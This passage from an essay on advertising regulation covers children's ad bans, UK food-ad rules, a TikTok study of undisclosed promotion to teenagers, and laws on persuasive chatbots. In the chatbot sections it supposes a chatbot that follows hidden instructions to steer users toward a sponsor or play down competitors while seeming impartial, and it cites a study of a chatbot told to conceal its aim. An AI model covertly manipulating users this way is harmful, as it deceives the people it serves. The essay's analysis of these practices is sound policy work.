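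Dhar and Baylis (2011) dealt with this problem more thoroughly, using household spending records from 1984 to 1992. They measured the gap in fast food purchases between the language group the ban affected and the one it didn't, then compared it with the gap between the same language groups in Ontario, which had no ban. They estimated that the ban made families 13 percent less likely to buy fast food in a given week. This assumes that, without the ban, the gap between language groups would have been the same in both provinces. If the estimate is right, the ban changed what families bought without teaching children the purpose of commercials.

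Sweden has banned television advertising aimed at children under 12 since it introduced commercial terrestrial television in the early 1990s. Supporters of the ban argued that younger children can't reliably recognize advertising or understand its purpose. But Swedish children also watched channels broadcast from Britain, and in 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that Sweden couldn't apply the ban to those channels. The ban's effect is hard to measure because the children it was meant to protect kept seeing commercials.

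### British rules that ignore the viewer's age

Britain handled the mixed-audience problem differently. Since 5 January 2026, according to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), advertisements for "identifiable" less healthy food and drink may not appear on television or on-demand services between 5:30 am and 9 pm, or in paid online media at any time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the television rule applies regardless of the programme or the typical age of its audience. The rule therefore protects a child watching a football match with adults before 9 pm, but it also prevents the adults from seeing these advertisements.

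The rules have wide exemptions. They cover only businesses with at least 250 employees, according to Wiggin, another law firm. BMJ Group's *Junk food advertising ban “loopholes” need to be closed, campaigners say* reports that companies can still advertise a brand name or logo without showing a product, and that the rules don't cover billboards. Brand characters are a harder case. Bhowmik's *M&M’s character infringes UK food advert rules* (2026) reports that the regulator ruled against an M&M's advertisement in July because of one of its characters.

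The test for which foods are "less healthy" dates from 2004–05. Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) checked the commercials from a single evening's television, the final of *Britain's Got Talent*, chosen because families watch it. Seven identifiable products in the regulated categories passed the old test, and the group estimated that six of them would fail an updated version. Retail Gazette's *Junk food chains getting around advert rules by using social media* (2026) reports a complaint by the charity Bite Back that large fast-food chains reach young people through social media.

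Early evidence is about the advertisements rather than children's diets. An advertising technology company found far fewer identifiable less healthy products and more celebrities in this year's Christmas campaigns (Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026)). System1, a firm that tests advertisements, reported in July that the predicted short-term effect of advertisements on sales in the affected food categories had fallen by 8.3 percent since 2025, while their predicted long-term benefit to brands had hardly changed.

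In Advanced Television's *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential* (2026), a System1 executive said the most successful brands had "simply become more entertaining", with more stories and characters and fewer close-ups of food. If Rozendaal and colleagues are right that advertising often reaches children through fun and feeling, the rules may partly defeat their purpose by pushing companies towards advertisements that children find harder to discount.

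### What the ban on profiling misses on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using profiling to choose advertisements for people they know to be minors. A video counts as an advertisement under the Act only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban does not apply if a brand pays only the influencer who made the video.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested what this means for teenagers. They set up pairs of automated TikTok accounts in Germany, one registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21. To simulate an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming, each pair spent a day searching for videos on that subject, watching them to the end and liking them. The accounts then scrolled for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025, and software sorted the 7,095 videos they were shown.

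| | Three accounts of minors | Three accounts of adults |
|---|---|---|
| All videos | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal advertisements, which the platform was paid to show | 28 | 515 |
| Other advertising, with the creator's label | 14 | 38 |
| Other advertising, without a label | 223 | 528 |
| All advertising | 265 | 1,081 |

TikTok seems to have followed the law. Minors saw just 28 formal advertisements, and only 4 matched the account's interest. But formal advertisements made up about a tenth of the advertising that minors saw, while unlabelled promotion made up 84 percent. Of the 237 advertisements that the ban didn't cover, 217 matched the account's interest.

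The match doesn't show that anyone aimed advertisements at these teenagers. Liking make-up videos brings an account more of them, and some of those promote products. TikTok's recommendation system may have treated the promotions like any other video. The result is much the same for a teenager, but a ban on targeting would have to cover ordinary recommendations to prevent it.

The exact shares are also uncertain. The beauty account received 169 of the 265 advertisements, so a different choice of interests could have changed the totals a lot. The software identified unlabelled advertising from signs such as discount codes and endorsements, which do not prove that anyone had paid. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the software's classification about nine times in ten.

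EU consumer law already bans hidden marketing, whoever gets the money. According to Solarova and colleagues, however, platforms have no duty to find it. TikTok has to give creators a way to label their promotions but doesn't have to act when they leave the label off. The researchers recommend defining advertising by its commercial purpose and making platforms responsible for missing labels.

The same choice of definition matters for chatbots. A rule that depends on payment would cover the sponsored hotel but not a hotel chain's own chatbot that quietly steers people towards the chain's emptiest hotel, because no sponsor pays for that recommendation. Guests are no better able to notice this steering than the sponsored kind.

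### Laws that reach chatbots

Few laws that now apply to persuasive chatbots address the chatbots' aims. The table lists separately what each law requires people to disclose and what it forbids.

| Law | Identity | Payment | Aim | Limits on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | No | No | Bans harmful manipulation |
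| EU Regulation 2024/900 | No | Names the sponsor of political advertising | Only that it is political | Limits targeting with personal data |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | If silence would mislead | If silence would mislead | If silence would mislead | Bans deceptive and unfair practices |
| California's bot law | If the bot would otherwise deceive people to win sales or votes | No | No | No |
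| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | Yes | Yes, for advertising in the chat | No | Limits use of chats to target advertising |

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbot providers to make sure that people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list manipulation among the risks that the article should reduce. But the duty does not apply when it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI, so the hotel chatbot might not have to give notice. The experiments with identity labels suggest that it would persuade just as well with a notice. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million, according to *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* (Feleppa, 2026).

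Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, whether or not the user notices. Because the effect can be enough, a company can't always escape the ban by denying that it meant to manipulate anyone. However, the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

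A chatbot that persuaded someone to pay $30 too much for a hotel room would hardly fall under the EU AI Act's prohibitions. One that talked people in financial distress into ruinous loans might, especially because Article 5 separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act's preamble adds that lawful, common advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

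Regulation 2024/900 comes closer to requiring disclosure of an aim, but only for political advertising. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data for targeting, viewers must also be told how they were selected. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* points out that the regulation doesn't govern chatbots and proposes it as a model for rules that would.

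Beales explains that under American law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. When a seller targets a particular group, the Federal Trade Commission asks what a reasonable member of that group would think. It acted against a commercial in which a ballerina doll seemed to pirouette on its own, because a child would expect the doll to do so at home even if an adult would suspect a trick.

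By the same reasoning, a chatbot that presents a paid recommendation as impartial could be deceptive even if every fact it gives about the hotel is true. But the commission would usually have to learn about the hidden instructions before it could act, and by then many guests would have paid.

The state laws are narrower. California's law, in effect since 2019, forbids using a bot that hides its artificial identity in order to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. People can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. Utah's 2025 law covers only mental health chatbots. If one of those chatbots advertises a product, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The company also may not use what people write to the chatbot to choose which products to advertise to them.

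### Whether adults should get the protection that children get

The reasoning behind the 1978 proposal can also apply to adults. Westen's team held that people are being deceived if they don't know someone is advertising to them. Age mattered because it explained why a child didn't know. An adult may not know because a company has hidden its instructions to an AI, and being older doesn't help them see those instructions.

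Beales thought the proposal had gone too far, but one of his arguments supports acting against hidden instructions. He contrasts the proposal with the commission's successes, which concerned practices that parents couldn't control. In the early 1990s, for example, television commercials urged children to phone Santa Claus or Popeye at $2 for the first minute, and the charge appeared on their parents' bill. Parents could switch off a cereal commercial but couldn't decline those charges. By this standard, users can decide for themselves how to treat a labelled box below an answer, but they can't avoid a secret instruction to play down four hotels.

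The objection from autonomy is that adults, unlike six-year-olds, can use a warning. The commission's staff considered a ban only because information couldn't help young children. British adults were about half as easily persuaded once they knew a chatbot's aim, so banning the chatbot instead of disclosing its aim would take away a conversation that some of them might want. Many people also ask for a recommendation because they want someone else to narrow the choice.

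American free speech law turns this objection into a legal limit. Since 1980 the Supreme Court has required any restriction on truthful advertising for a lawful product to serve a substantial interest, advance it directly and go no further than necessary. Beales describes how the court applied this test in 2001 to a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The court accepted that preventing children from smoking was a compelling aim, but it struck down the ban because it kept too much truthful information from adults. A rule that treated every chatbot user like a child would face the same difficulty. But the test doesn't protect misleading advertising, so it leaves room for rules against concealed sponsorship. Political argument has stronger protection than advertising, which makes rules for campaign chatbots harder to defend.

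Some persuasion does people good, such as a health service's chatbot that encourages vaccination. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's aim reduced the campaign's influence and damaged its reputation. People who saw the disclosure rated the campaign's methods about a third of a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and supported stronger penalties against it by a similar margin. An honest health campaign might suffer the same damage. But the disclosure in the study also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, and a health service has no need to give that instruction.

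The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for a ban wherever disclosure works. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise misstate its chatbot's purpose. Disclosure is less promising for shopping, since the warning and "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment removed little of the chatbot's influence. If better notices also fail there, the staff's reasoning about six-year-olds, that only limits on conduct can protect people when information doesn't, would apply to adults shopping with a chatbot.

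Such limits would be difficult to write. The commission's staff found that a ban based on tooth decay might have stopped commercials for raisins but allowed them for soft drinks. A regulator who tried to ban faint praise for a sponsor's competitors would have similar trouble, because some competing hotels deserve only faint praise. It would be easier to ban instructions to play down competitors, because a company has to write them somewhere and an inspector can read them. But that ban wouldn't cover a bias that a model picked up in training without any such instruction.
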